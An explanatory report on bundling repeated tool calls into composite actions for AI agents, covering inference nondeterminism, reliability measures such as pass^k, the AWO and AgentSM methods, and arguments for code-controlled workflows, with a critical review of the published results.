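# Replacing repeated model reasoning with fixed composite tool actions: effects on the predictability and reliability of AI agents

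## How tool-using agents work and what a composite action changes

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. The tools are software that can, for example, search a database or send an email. Businesses use agents for customer support, software engineering and web tasks, and much of that work is repetitive. The model reasons afresh before every tool call, which adds delay and expense and creates another point where runs of the same task can diverge. A developer can instead bundle a recurring sequence of calls into a composite action, a single tool that runs the calls in a set order as ordinary code, without calling the model between them. Some researchers call this a "meta-tool" or "skill". How much it improves an agent's predictability or reliability depends on which decisions move from the model to the code and on what causes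 runs to vary.

### The agent loop

*Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes a common agent design called the ReAct loop, short for "reasoning and acting". The model receives a user's request, writes out some reasoning, and then either answers or picks a tool. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description of when to use it, and a schema listing its arguments and return values. To call a tool, the model writes structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments. The surrounding software parses that text, runs the tool and returns the result. The model then reasons again using the result, and the loop repeats until the model determines that the task is complete. The agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of calls, arguments and results in one run.

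Their example is a hypothetical company whose agent can search for employees, fetch documents, manage staff profiles and send emails. Suppose someone asks it for Alice's passport. The agent has two atomic tools for this, each of which performs one operation. The model first reasons that it needs Alice's employee identifier and calls SEARCH_EMPLOYEE. It reads the identifier from the returned record, reasons that it can now fetch the file, and calls GET_DOCUMENT. When the passport arrives, the model runs a third time to reply to the user.

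An agent asked to summarise Bob's latest performance review and add it to his profile might start by calling the same two tools with different arguments. Recorded runs overlap in this way too. On AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday applications, Abuzakuk and colleagues found that at least 14.3% of tasks had followed an equivalent trajectory after five steps.

### Where runs diverge

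Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round of the loop as a chain:

S → Y → A → O → S′

The state S holds everything the system has at a given moment, from the user's goal to the contents of the database. The model generates text Y from S, software parses Y into an action A, the outside world returns an observation O, and the system updates its state to S′. Two runs can diverge at any of these steps.

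The step from S to Y contains the deliberate randomness. A model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder then draws the next token with a pseudo-random number generator. Raising a setting called temperature makes the decoder more likely to draw less probable tokens. At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), which should remove the randomness. Developers cannot always choose that setting. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026, can return an error.

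Even where users can set the temperature to zero, identical requests can produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from Thinking Machines Lab, explains how this happens. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions affects the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the order of additions depends partly on the batch size. The same batch gives the same answer every time, but users can't control how many other requests the server is handling, so their results vary with its load. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one the model selects.

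The lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With routines rewritten so that the order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

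That repair slows the model down. In the lab's test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. It also describes a per-request seed that makes runs repeatable above temperature zero. Other serving programs can use the same method, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving frameworks have begun to adopt such routines. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026), greedy decoding is still not reproducible by default. A company that rents a model through an API usually cannot turn on deterministic inference. Anthropic tells its customers that identical inputs may give different outputs even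 at temperature zero.

Batch size is one of several numerical causes, and number format is another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token fluctuated several times more in the common 16-bit format BF16 than in FP16, which keeps more digits. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences barely move token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly shift those between 0.2 and 0.8. Numerical noise should therefore rarely change an agent's next call when the model gives GET_DOCUMENT a probability near 1, and should change it more often when two tools are about equally likely.

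The remaining variation comes from outside the model. Databases change, web pages move and services time out, and fixing the random seed does not prevent this, as Hydari and Iqbal stress. The software around the model also adds variation, for example when it retrieves different background documents into the prompt or rejects a malformed call and tries again. The computer an agent works on matters too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources.

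A different token can change the rest of an agent's run, whereas in a chatbot it often changes only the wording. For example, one run of the passport task might search for "Alice" and get a list of several employees, while another might search for her full name and get a single record. The two runs then continue from different states.

### What the composite action removes

Abuzakuk and colleagues combine the two passport tools into one, GET_EMPLOYEE_AND_DOCUMENT, which reduces the number of model calls from three to two. The model calls the tool with Alice's name and the type of document. Code then runs the search, takes the identifier from the record, passes it to the document service and returns the passport.

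In the model call that the composite action removes, the model had to recognise that the search had found the right person, copy the identifier correctly, and choose whether to fetch the document, search again, ask the user or give up. The code now determines all of this in advance, so sampling and batch size cannot affect it. The search results can still change from day to day, because the composite action queries the same live database.

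To settle a decision in advance, somebody has to write a rule for it. Suppose the company employs two people called Alice. A model that sees both records might compare departments or ask the user which Alice they mean. A composite action needs a rule for that case, such as taking the first match, stopping with an error, or returning both records so the model can choose. If earlier runs never included two Alices, they may not show which rule to use. A decision that earlier runs do not settle is a residual decision, and handing it back to the model or to a person is a fallback. If the developer chooses to take the first match and that match is wrong, the agent will fetch the wrong passport every time.

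The model still decides whether to call the composite action and what arguments to give it. Developers cannot always force the call. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists forced tool use among the features that model no longer supports. A request that requires it to call any tool, or a particular one, returns an error, and the documentation recommends saying in the prompt when a tool applies. A strict mode can guarantee that the arguments fit the schema, but the model can still fill in the wrong name.

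Choosing between a composite action and its atomic parts is difficult enough that some researchers train models to do it. *CIPO* (2026) branches from the same point in a task, tries the alternatives, and uses the difference in their outcomes to teach the model when a composite action works better than step-by-step control.

### Three degrees of fixing

A composite action is a stronger way to make an agent follow a routine than written guidance, which the model may or may not follow, but a weaker way than a compiled workflow. In a compiled workflow, code controls the whole procedure, including which step runs next, when to branch, repeat or retry, and when to stop. The passport task could be implemented in any of these three ways.

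| Degree of fixing | The passport task | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | The instructions say to look up the identifier before fetching a document | Every call and argument, including whether to heed the advice |
| Composite action beside atomic tools | GET_EMPLOYEE_AND_DOCUMENT joins the two original tools | Whether to use it, with what arguments, and everything before and after |
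| Compiled workflow | A program takes the request, runs the search and the fetch, and handles errors | Nothing, or a marked step such as finding the name in an email |

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents in a simulated shop and airline, illustrates the difference between guidance and code. The agent receives a policy document, but code enforces only some of its rules. The airline's software refuses any charge to a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The baggage allowance, which depends on membership status and cabin class, appears only in the policy document. The agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for and enter the number, and the software accepts it even if it is wrong.

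An agent given composite actions keeps its atomic tools, so it can still take the separate steps when no composite action suits the task. Abuzakuk and colleagues find their composite actions by looking for repeated sequences in past trajectories, and describe them as "additional static and deterministic routes" that the agent can take. *AgentSM* (2026) applies the idea to agents that turn questions into database queries. It merges tools that regularly occur together into one called local_exploration, and a language model writes the name and summary the agent uses to recognise it.

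A compiled workflow removes that freedom for the procedure it covers, though it can contain agents. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced "dynamic workflows", programs that run many agents in phases and combine their results, for jobs such as reviewing hundreds of documents. Code fixes the order of the phases, while each agent within a phase still runs its own loop. An agent also writes the program, so two requests for the same job could produce different workflows, each fixed once it starts.

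### Measuring reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a set period under set conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition does not yet transfer to agents. An agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route, which makes "failure" ambiguous, and nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages it will encounter. They instead propose a set of measurable properties grouped under four dimensions, which they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

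- Consistency is how alike repeated runs of the same task are. They measure it in outcomes, in the types and order of the actions, and in resources such as time and cost.
- Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Their tests inject tool failures, alter data formats and reword the instructions, then compare accuracy with the undisturbed runs.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its success. An agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed about 80% of the time, and its confidence should be higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.
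- Safety is how often the agent breaks set constraints, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how much harm results. They keep it out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

Their "predictability" is narrower than the sense that matters for composite actions, which is how well an observer can predict what an agent will do and whether it will succeed. Either kind can exist without the other. An engineer who reads the code of GET_EMPLOYEE_AND_DOCUMENT knows which calls it will make, even though the code produces no confidence estimate. An agent might also judge its own chances of success accurately but take different steps on every run.

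For outcome consistency they give a formula. Run each of T tasks several times, let p be the share of a task's runs that succeed, and take the average over tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

The expression comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by that peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Nine successes in ten give 0.64, and three in five give 0.04. Small samples inflate the score somewhat. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and with five runs an agent with a 50% chance of success on each would score 0.2 on average rather than 0. An earlier preprint of their paper contained a mistake in this calculation, so consistency figures quoted from it may differ from the published ones.

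Because the formula rewards steady failure as much as steady success, it needs to be read beside a measure that counts only success. Yao and colleagues introduced one, pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"): the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. If a task has n recorded runs and c of them succeeded, the estimates are:

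pass^k = average over tasks of (c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three runs, it has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing all three and about a 98% chance of passing at least one. The 98% figure is useful to a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but the 42% figure matters more for an agent that handles refunds, because each customer gets one attempt and the company wants it to go right for all of them.

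An agent's average success rate isn't enough to calculate its pass^k, because the chance of success varies between tasks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single try. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would have passed eight runs in a row about 2% of the time. The measured pass^8 was about 25%, because the agent could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

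Two hypothetical agents with the same 60% success rate show the extremes of consistency. The first always solves the same 60% of its tasks and always fails the rest, so its outcome consistency is 1, and its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 60%. The second has a 60% chance of solving each task on any run, which gives it an outcome consistency of 0.04 over many runs, a pass^5 of about 8% and a pass@5 of about 99%. An operator can find out which tasks the first agent fails and give those to a person, but can't do this with the second agent because it is equally likely to fail any task.

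## The case for adding composite tools and letting the model choose

Supporters of adding composite actions alongside an agent's atomic tools expect the agent to make fewer mistakes on routine work and still handle requests nobody planned for. Abuzakuk and colleagues argue for this approach in agents that operate apps and websites, and *AgentSM* makes a similar case for agents that query databases.

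### The argument from shorter runs

Most of an agent's tools began as API endpoints, which programmers designed for other programmers. Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of making a Spotify playlist, which takes separate requests to get authorisation, create an empty playlist and then add the songs. A programmer works out that sequence once, but an agent works it out again for every user and can make a mistake at any step.

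Bundling the sequence removes some of those decisions. It also shortens the agent's context, the text the model reads before each decision, which grows with every call and result. Abuzakuk and colleagues expect a model to make more errors as its context fills up. *AgentSM* notes that developers often cap the number of steps an agent may take, so an agent that spends many of them opening files may reach the cap before it has an answer. A small error can also spoil a long run. For example, an agent may abandon a correct line of reasoning for a worse one after a trivial syntax error in a database query.

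Supporters could shorten runs by fixing the whole procedure, but they think this would make the agent too inflexible. In *AgentSM*, the agent chose to run a similarity search over the table descriptions for only about 30% of questions on one database. A pipeline that always ran the search would have wasted a step on the other questions and filled the context with irrelevant text. Abuzakuk and colleagues keep the atomic tools available, so they describe their method as "not reducing the dynamicity of the agent".

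Bundling tools into a composite tool can be compared to function inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a small function with the function's own code. Some compilers use records of earlier runs to choose which functions to inline, much as developers can use an agent's past runs to choose which tools to bundle. But inlining leaves the program's results unchanged, whereas a new tool lengthens the tool list in the model's input for every decision. This can change the agent's behaviour even in tasks where it never calls the new tool.

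Removing a decision prevents failures only if the model sometimes gets that decision wrong. A model that always logs in to Spotify correctly will save time with a one-step login, but it won't solve more tasks unless the shorter context helps it later. The model can also misuse the extra tools, for example by calling a composite action when the task needs only one of its steps.

### How AWO finds composite actions

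Abuzakuk and colleagues' Agent Workflow Optimization (AWO) uses the tool calls from past runs to list sequences worth bundling. It does not use the model's written reasoning.

AWO first turns the calls into a state graph, in which each run is a path from a shared root. Each node represents the calls the agent has made so far, and each edge represents the decision to make the next call.

Few runs match exactly, so the next step is to merge nodes that differ only in ways that don't matter. For example, an agent that deletes two calendar events ends up in the same state whichever it deletes first. Someone who knows the tools has to write the merging rules. For AppWorld, Abuzakuk and colleagues wrote rules that ignore the order and repetition of calls that only read data but keep the order of calls that change something. Other rules replace specific values, such as a user's number, with a placeholder,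 let calls to unrelated apps swap places, and turn repeated actions, such as paging through search results, into a loop. In a sample of 82 GPT-4o runs with 2,427 calls, these rules reduced the graph from 2,428 nodes to 249.

The rules shrank the graph much less on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, where it went from 6,216 nodes to 5,189, a reduction of 16.5%. There the rules mostly replace the numbers that identify buttons and text boxes with a purpose, so clicking element 4 on the Reddit site becomes "start search". The agent's paths on these sites also diverge early, which leaves less to merge.

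AWO then gives each edge a weight, the number of runs that follow it, and searches the merged graph:

1. List every pair of consecutive calls whose edge has a weight of at least T, a threshold that the developer sets. Take the heaviest pair, or the one nearest the root if there is a tie.
2. Look at the calls that come next. If one of them carries more than half of the total weight leaving the last call, add it to the sequence. Repeat until no call qualifies.
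3. Save the sequence as a candidate composite action, and compress the graph by replacing the sequence with a single node.
4. Search the compressed graph in the same way, and stop when no pair reaches T.

Suppose the company with the passport agent has 100 recorded runs and sets T at 25. In 60 of the runs, the agent starts by searching for an employee, and in the other 40 it looks up an address and sends an email. The invented counts below show how many runs go from one call to the next, and how these numbers fall as AWO creates two composite actions. UPDATE_PROFILE edits an employee's profile.

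| From one call to the next | Recorded runs | After the first composite action | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEARCH_EMPLOYEE → GET_DOCUMENT | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| SEARCH_EMPLOYEE → UPDATE_PROFILE | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GET_DOCUMENT → GET_ADDRESS | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| GET_DOCUMENT → UPDATE_PROFILE | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GET_ADDRESS → SEND_EMAIL, after fetching a document | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| GET_ADDRESS → GET_DOCUMENT, for a second document | 15 | 15 | 15 |
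| GET_ADDRESS → SEND_EMAIL, at the start of a run | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 80 |

The heaviest edge, with 50 runs, joins SEARCH_EMPLOYEE to GET_DOCUMENT. Of those 50 runs, 30 go on to GET_ADDRESS. This is more than half, so AWO adds GET_ADDRESS to the sequence. The 30 runs then split into two branches of 15. Neither branch has more than half, so the first composite action stops at three calls. It removes two model calls from each of the 30 runs, or 60 in total.

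The heaviest edge in the compressed graph joins GET_ADDRESS to SEND_EMAIL in the 40 runs that start with GET_ADDRESS. These two calls become the second composite action. No remaining edge reaches a weight of 25, so the search ends. The model now makes 80 decisions between calls instead of 180.

Bundling only the first two calls would have saved one model call in each of 50 runs, for a total of 50. Adding the third saves two in each of 30 runs, for a total of 60. A third call increases the total saving whenever more than half of the runs continue, so the more-than-half rule works in this case. The rule is less exact for longer sequences. A fourth call raises the saving per run from two model calls to three, so adding it increases the total saving only if more than two-thirds of the runs continue. AWO would add it even if only 60% did, although a later round might create a shorter action for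 the runs left out.

The weights don't distinguish sending an email from any other call, even though a sent email can't be taken back. The second composite action in the example would send the message before the model saw the address. Developers therefore have to decide which candidates to build. Abuzakuk and colleagues found that many of AppWorld's candidates were impractical, so they got only a handful of tools from the heavily compressed graph.

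In another test, a language model wrote the merging rules. On runs of 168 AppWorld tasks, its rules reduced the graph from 5,432 nodes to 1,163 over 100 rounds. However, the model failed to merge whole paths as a human expert had, and it could produce thousands of rules, too many to check easily. A rule that wrongly treats two states as equivalent can lead to a faulty composite action, so AWO still depends on an expert.

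### Results on apps and websites

Abuzakuk and colleagues built five composite actions for AppWorld: login routines for Spotify, Venmo, a phone, a file system and a notes app. Each one fetches the user's stored passwords and passes the right one to the app's login call.

They built two more actions for each of VisualWebArena's three websites, which imitate Reddit, a classifieds site and a shop. One types a search query and presses the button. The other posts a comment on the Reddit and classifieds sites, or leaves a review on the shop site. The review action is the longest, with six calls: it opens the review tab, scrolls down, sets the star rating, fills in two text boxes and submits the form.

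These routines require little judgement once the agent has decided what to search for or write. The experiment therefore tests composite actions in favourable conditions, where a fixed sequence is unlikely to go wrong.

VisualWebArena has 910 tasks, such as buying the cheapest colour photo printer and sending it to a particular person. The agent clicks, types and scrolls, with one action per model call. On AppWorld's 168 test tasks, the agent writes code that can call several tools at once, so bundling two calls reduces model calls only indirectly. Abuzakuk and colleagues tested two commercial models from autumn 2025, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, all at temperature 1.

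The standard errors in the table below estimate how much each change in success could vary by chance. GPT-OSS attempted only the Reddit part of VisualWebArena, using text without images.

| Benchmark and model | Success without → with composite actions | Change (standard error), in points | Change in model calls | Tasks that used a composite action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GPT 5.1 | 20.9% → 21.5% | +0.6 (1.9) | −5.6% | 30.6% |
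| VisualWebArena, Claude 4.5 | 25.0% → 29.2% | +4.2 (2.1) | −10.2% | 16.3% |
| VisualWebArena Reddit, GPT-OSS | 6.1% → 10.9% | +4.8 (3.1) | +19.0% | 31.5% |
| AppWorld, GPT 5.1 | 69.6% → 73.2% | +3.6 (4.9) | −11.9% | 98.2% |
| AppWorld, Claude 4.5 | 89.3% → 85.7% | −3.6 (3.6) | −7.6% | 98.2% |
| AppWorld, GPT-OSS | 14.3% → 16.1% | +1.8 (3.9) | +4.2% | 39.3% |

The VisualWebArena results varied somewhat by site. Claude improved on all three sites, by 3.1 to 4.5 points. GPT 5.1 improved slightly on the Reddit and shopping sites, but fell from 24.5% to 22.9% on the classifieds site.

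Both commercial models made fewer calls on both benchmarks, and their costs fell by between 4.2% and 15.0%. GPT 5.1's average time on AppWorld tasks fell from 267 seconds to 201, but Claude's rose from 76 to 88. The clearest time saving comes from a working system at Amazon, an agent that diagnoses warehouse alarms. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's median response time fell by 42% when it could call ready-made tools for repeated steps.

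GPT-OSS made more calls with the composite actions than without them. On AppWorld, its API calls per task rose from 37.2 to 52.5. Abuzakuk and colleagues observed that it often failed to keep track of what it had already done and chose a composite action to proceed. It still solved more tasks on both benchmarks, and its gain on the Reddit tasks is the largest in the table. If that gain is real, shorter runs can't explain it, because its runs became longer.

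### How much of the gain could be chance

When an agent attempts n tasks under each of two conditions and succeeds at rates p₁ and p₂, a simple estimate of the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For Claude on VisualWebArena, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.250 × 0.750 + 0.292 × 0.708) / 910], or 2.1 points, so the gain of 4.2 points is about two standard errors. If composite actions made no difference, a change at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in 23. But the table contains six comparisons, and even then the chance that at least one of them would give a result this unlikely is nearly one in four.

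The margin may be slightly smaller still. Abuzakuk and colleagues report the total number of model calls and the average per task, and dividing the total by the average gives about 805 tasks for Claude, not 910. With 805 tasks, the gain is 1.9 standard errors.

All the other changes are smaller relative to their standard errors. On AppWorld, GPT 5.1's gain and Claude's loss are each six tasks out of 168. Two runs of an unchanged agent could easily differ by nearly that much. For example, if the agent had a 50% chance of success on 40 of the tasks and its results on the rest never varied, its score would typically change by about four tasks between runs.

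The formula treats the two conditions as unrelated, although the agent attempted the same tasks in both. A task-by-task comparison would be more informative, but the published totals don't allow one. Claude's net loss of six tasks might mean that it failed six it had previously solved and gained none, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Or it might have lost 13 and gained seven, in which case chance would produce a gap at least that large about 26% of the time.

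The average of the six changes, with more weight on the more precise ones, is a gain of about 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 if the comparisons are treated as independent. The results therefore suggest a small improvement in task success but are also compatible with no improvement.

These results can't show how consistent the agents are. Outcome consistency and pass^k both require repeated runs of the same task under the same condition, and Abuzakuk and colleagues describe none.

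Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *AT-AT*, tested a related method at Netflix with a stronger design. Their system uses an agent's past runs to improve the descriptions and code of its existing tools, rather than bundling them. They kept some customer-service tasks out of the improvement process and ran the agent 30 times on each, with both the old and the new tools. They then shuffled the "old" and "new" labels within each task to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they observed.

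On airline tasks, success rose by 7 points, from 52.2% to 59.2%, but shuffling produced a difference that large 23% of the time. On telecom tasks, success rose by 7.25 points, and shuffling produced a difference that large only 0.3% of the time. Even with 30 runs per task, we can be much more confident in the telecom gain than in the airline gain, though they are almost the same size. Claude's 4.2-point gain on VisualWebArena was measured without repeated runs.

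### Whether the composite actions caused the changes

If composite actions help by shortening runs, tasks that use them should take fewer steps. On AppWorld, GPT 5.1 took an average of 2.63 fewer steps in tasks where it used a login routine. It used one in nearly every task, so these savings account for almost all of the drop in its average from 21.8 to 19.2 model calls per task.

The VisualWebArena figures fit less well. Claude made 1.1 fewer calls per task on average but used a composite action in only 16.3% of tasks. To account for the whole saving, those tasks would have to save nearly seven calls each on average. A search action saves one call each time, and the review action saves only five. An agent can search several times in a task, but it would need many searches to make up the difference.

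Likewise, if the gain in success came only from the tasks that used a composite action, Claude's success rate on those tasks would have to rise by about 26 points. So some of the gain probably comes from chance, or from Claude behaving differently because it had more tools to choose from.

Claude's loss on AppWorld is also hard to explain. Abuzakuk and colleagues checked by hand that the login routines were appropriate, and they attribute the loss to randomness in tasks that did not use them. But the net loss was six tasks, and only about three of the 168 tasks did not use a login routine. Randomness is still a plausible cause, but then it must also have affected tasks in which Claude used one.

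Logging in was probably not a major source of failure for Claude. AppWorld tasks consistently require a login, and Claude solved 150 of the 168 tasks without the composite actions. Failed logins could therefore have caused at most 18 failures, and probably caused far fewer. The same actions could help GPT 5.1 more, since it failed 51 tasks without them.

On VisualWebArena, GPT 5.1 used composite actions about twice as often as Claude did, so an engineer cannot predict from a search action's code whether a particular model will call it. The engineer would need to watch the model work, and might need to do so again after every change of model.

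### Testing on the same tasks

A method that learns tools from past runs needs to be tested on new tasks, because the tools might suit only the tasks it learned from. Abuzakuk and colleagues do not describe separating the tasks used for learning from those used for testing. They analysed AppWorld runs from "across the full benchmark". Their VisualWebArena graph has 870 end states before merging, so it must cover most of the 910 tasks they used for testing.

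The overlap probably did little to inflate these results. Agents would have logged in to apps in any sample of AppWorld runs and used search boxes in any sample of web tasks. These routines are also general enough to work on new tasks within the same apps and sites. A more specialised composite action, such as one that finds a performance review and emails it to a manager, would be more likely to fit only the tasks it was based on.

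The experiment therefore shows that AWO can find obvious routines, but not how well its composite actions work on new tasks. AWO relies on future tasks resembling past ones. A company could test this by building composite actions from one month's requests and trying them on the next month's.

The benefit may also depend on the model. *CIPO* retested AWO with two much smaller models on three other benchmarks, and AWO had a lower success rate than an ordinary agent in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

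### Composite actions for exploring databases

*AgentSM* reports a far larger effect than AWO's. It tested agents on Spider 2.0 Lite, a benchmark of 547 questions about realistic business databases, some with thousands of columns. For each question, the agent has to write a database query that returns the correct answer. It first has to find out which tables exist and what they contain, and it often repeats this exploration for different questions about the same database.

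The agent could combine several tool calls in one step, because it acts by writing code. In practice it rarely did: most of 327 recorded steps contained one tool call or none, even when the next call was easy to foresee. *AgentSM* therefore bundles a sequence of tools t₁ to tₖ when it appears in a large enough share of past runs:

f(t₁, …, tₖ) / N ≥ τ

Here f is the number of runs that contain the sequence, N is the total number of runs, and τ is a threshold the developer chooses.

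Bundled tools must also belong to the same phase of the work, such as exploring the data or checking an answer. Tools that appear in several phases stay separate so that the agent can use them freely, and a cap on bundle length prevents everything from merging into one tool. These rules are simpler than AWO's and don't need an expert to decide which states are equivalent.

The local_exploration tool combines two steps that often start a run. It reads a file of background knowledge, then the definitions of the database's tables. Both steps only read files, so combining them can waste some context but can't damage the data.

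The full system also has a memory, which lets the agent read notes from an earlier exploration of the same database before it answers a question. To measure how much each part contributes, *AgentSM* removed the parts one at a time and ran each version on a random sample of 75 questions.

| Version | Correct answers | Average steps | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.0% | 16.0 | 252 seconds |
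| Without composite actions | 16.2% | 20.8 | 524 seconds |
| Without notes from earlier explorations | 17.3% | 20.4 | 349 seconds |

Removing the composite actions lowered accuracy by 35.8 points, or about five standard errors, so sampling error is a very unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is harder to explain, because joining two file-reading steps should save about one step per run, but the difference was nearly five steps.

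*AgentSM* attributes the gain in accuracy to shorter runs, which leave the agent more steps to write and correct its query before it reaches the cap. However, running out of steps caused only 5% of the full system's failures on the Snowflake databases, where its error rate was highest. The cap may have mattered more without composite actions, but the published breakdown of failures doesn't cover that version.

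A comparison with an ordinary coding agent, which had neither composite actions nor notes, raises further doubts. That agent answered 24.7% of the full set of 547 questions correctly. Both reduced versions scored lower on the sample, even though each kept one of the two features. The sample does not seem unusually difficult, since the full system scored higher on it than on the whole benchmark (52.0% against 44.8%).

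Taken at face value, these figures mean that either feature alone makes the agent slightly worse, while the two together double its accuracy. The features may depend on each other, or removing the composite actions may have disrupted something else, such as the agent's access to the files those actions read. A clearer experiment would give the agent the same files and notes in both versions and change only whether it could read them in one call.

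One of *AgentSM*'s stated aims is to make agents behave more consistently from run to run. The paper reports accuracy, steps, tokens and time for each version, but not how much repeated attempts at the same question differed.

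## The case for taking the model out of the control flow

Supporters of composite actions let the model choose when to use them. Others think the model shouldn't choose the next step at all when the procedure is already known. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a program should run the whole control flow and call the model only for steps that need reasoning or writing.

### Why a loop should be code

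An agent has to loop, branch, order steps and handle errors exactly as specified, but many outputs could be acceptable when it interprets a request or summarises a document. Qi and colleagues argue that programming languages already do the exact work perfectly, while language models are suited to the open-ended work. In the ReAct loop, the model does both kinds of work, so even the decision to repeat a step depends on sampling.

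One example is a task to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. An agent that controls the loop might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or start the report too early. A three-line loop in ordinary code fetches every page once and calls the model only to write the summaries and the report.

Small risks of error add up over a long task. If the model makes each control decision correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it makes n decisions correctly with probability qⁿ. For 50 decisions, that is about 61% when q is 99% and about 95% when q is 99.9%. A better model raises this probability but can't guarantee success, which is why Qi and colleagues blame the design of agents rather than the weakness of current models.

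The formula overstates the risk of failure because it treats every error as final. An agent that skips the fifth page may notice the gap while writing the report and go back. The program's guarantee is also limited, because a loop visits every page on its list even if the list is wrong.

Moving control into code also shortens what the model reads. Suppose function A calls function B, which asks the model question C and then question D. When the model answers D, it sees the context of A and B and a one-line summary of C, but not the work behind C. Qi and colleagues conclude that context length depends on how deeply calls are nested, not on the number of steps. This isn't quite true of long loops, because B keeps a summary of every call that has returned. A loop over 1,000 pages would leave 1,000 summaries, though still much shorter than full transcripts.

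Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent solved 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard, where it could take 100 steps, but the leaderboard total appears to include categories beyond the three that the agent covered. Within those three categories, the agent also scored higher: 93.5% against 78.5% on Chrome tasks, 80.0% against 60.2% on tasks that span several applications, and 100% against 91.7% on operating-system tasks. The two set-ups may differ in more than what controls the loop, so it is uncertain how much of the gain comes from giving that control to a program.

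Qi and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a known structure. They accept that a model may be better at directing open-ended research or brainstorming.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

The same argument applies to rules, because a model may not follow a rule in its prompt, but code can enforce it. For example, a programmer can give a coding agent a commit function that always runs a style checker first.

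Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba made an earlier version of this case in *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025). In their system, an expert writes the procedure as source code, called a blueprint, and the model handles only marked steps, such as interpreting an error log. They tested it on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent must plan trips that follow common-sense rules, such as ending in the home city, and meet the traveller's requirements, such as a budget.

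With Claude Sonnet 4, the blueprint produced a fully valid plan 35.56% of the time, compared with 18% for ATLAS, a system of several cooperating agents, and 10.4% for an ordinary ReAct agent. To check whether the blueprint won only because its programmers had given it more rules, Qiu and colleagues added the same rules to the other agents' prompts and ran another test on 100 tasks. The blueprint scored 37.2 and ATLAS 24.5.

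This experiment is useful because it separates knowing a rule from being unable to break it. But the scores are hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues define them as the average of the share of common-sense rules satisfied and the share of user requirements satisfied. By that definition, their main results would give the blueprint about 71 and ATLAS about 64, a much narrower gap than the one reported.

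Other figures in the study are also inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues describe a test of 1,000 tasks, but 35.56% matches 64 successes out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set. They count 11 times that the blueprint broke a common-sense rule, yet they also report that about 46% of its plans broke at least one such rule. The evidence therefore favours the blueprint but doesn't establish how large its advantage is.

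The blueprint also broke more of the travellers' own requirements than ATLAS did, 336 against 265. Code enforces only the rules written into it, and Qiu and colleagues say that adding code to check those requirements would close the gap.

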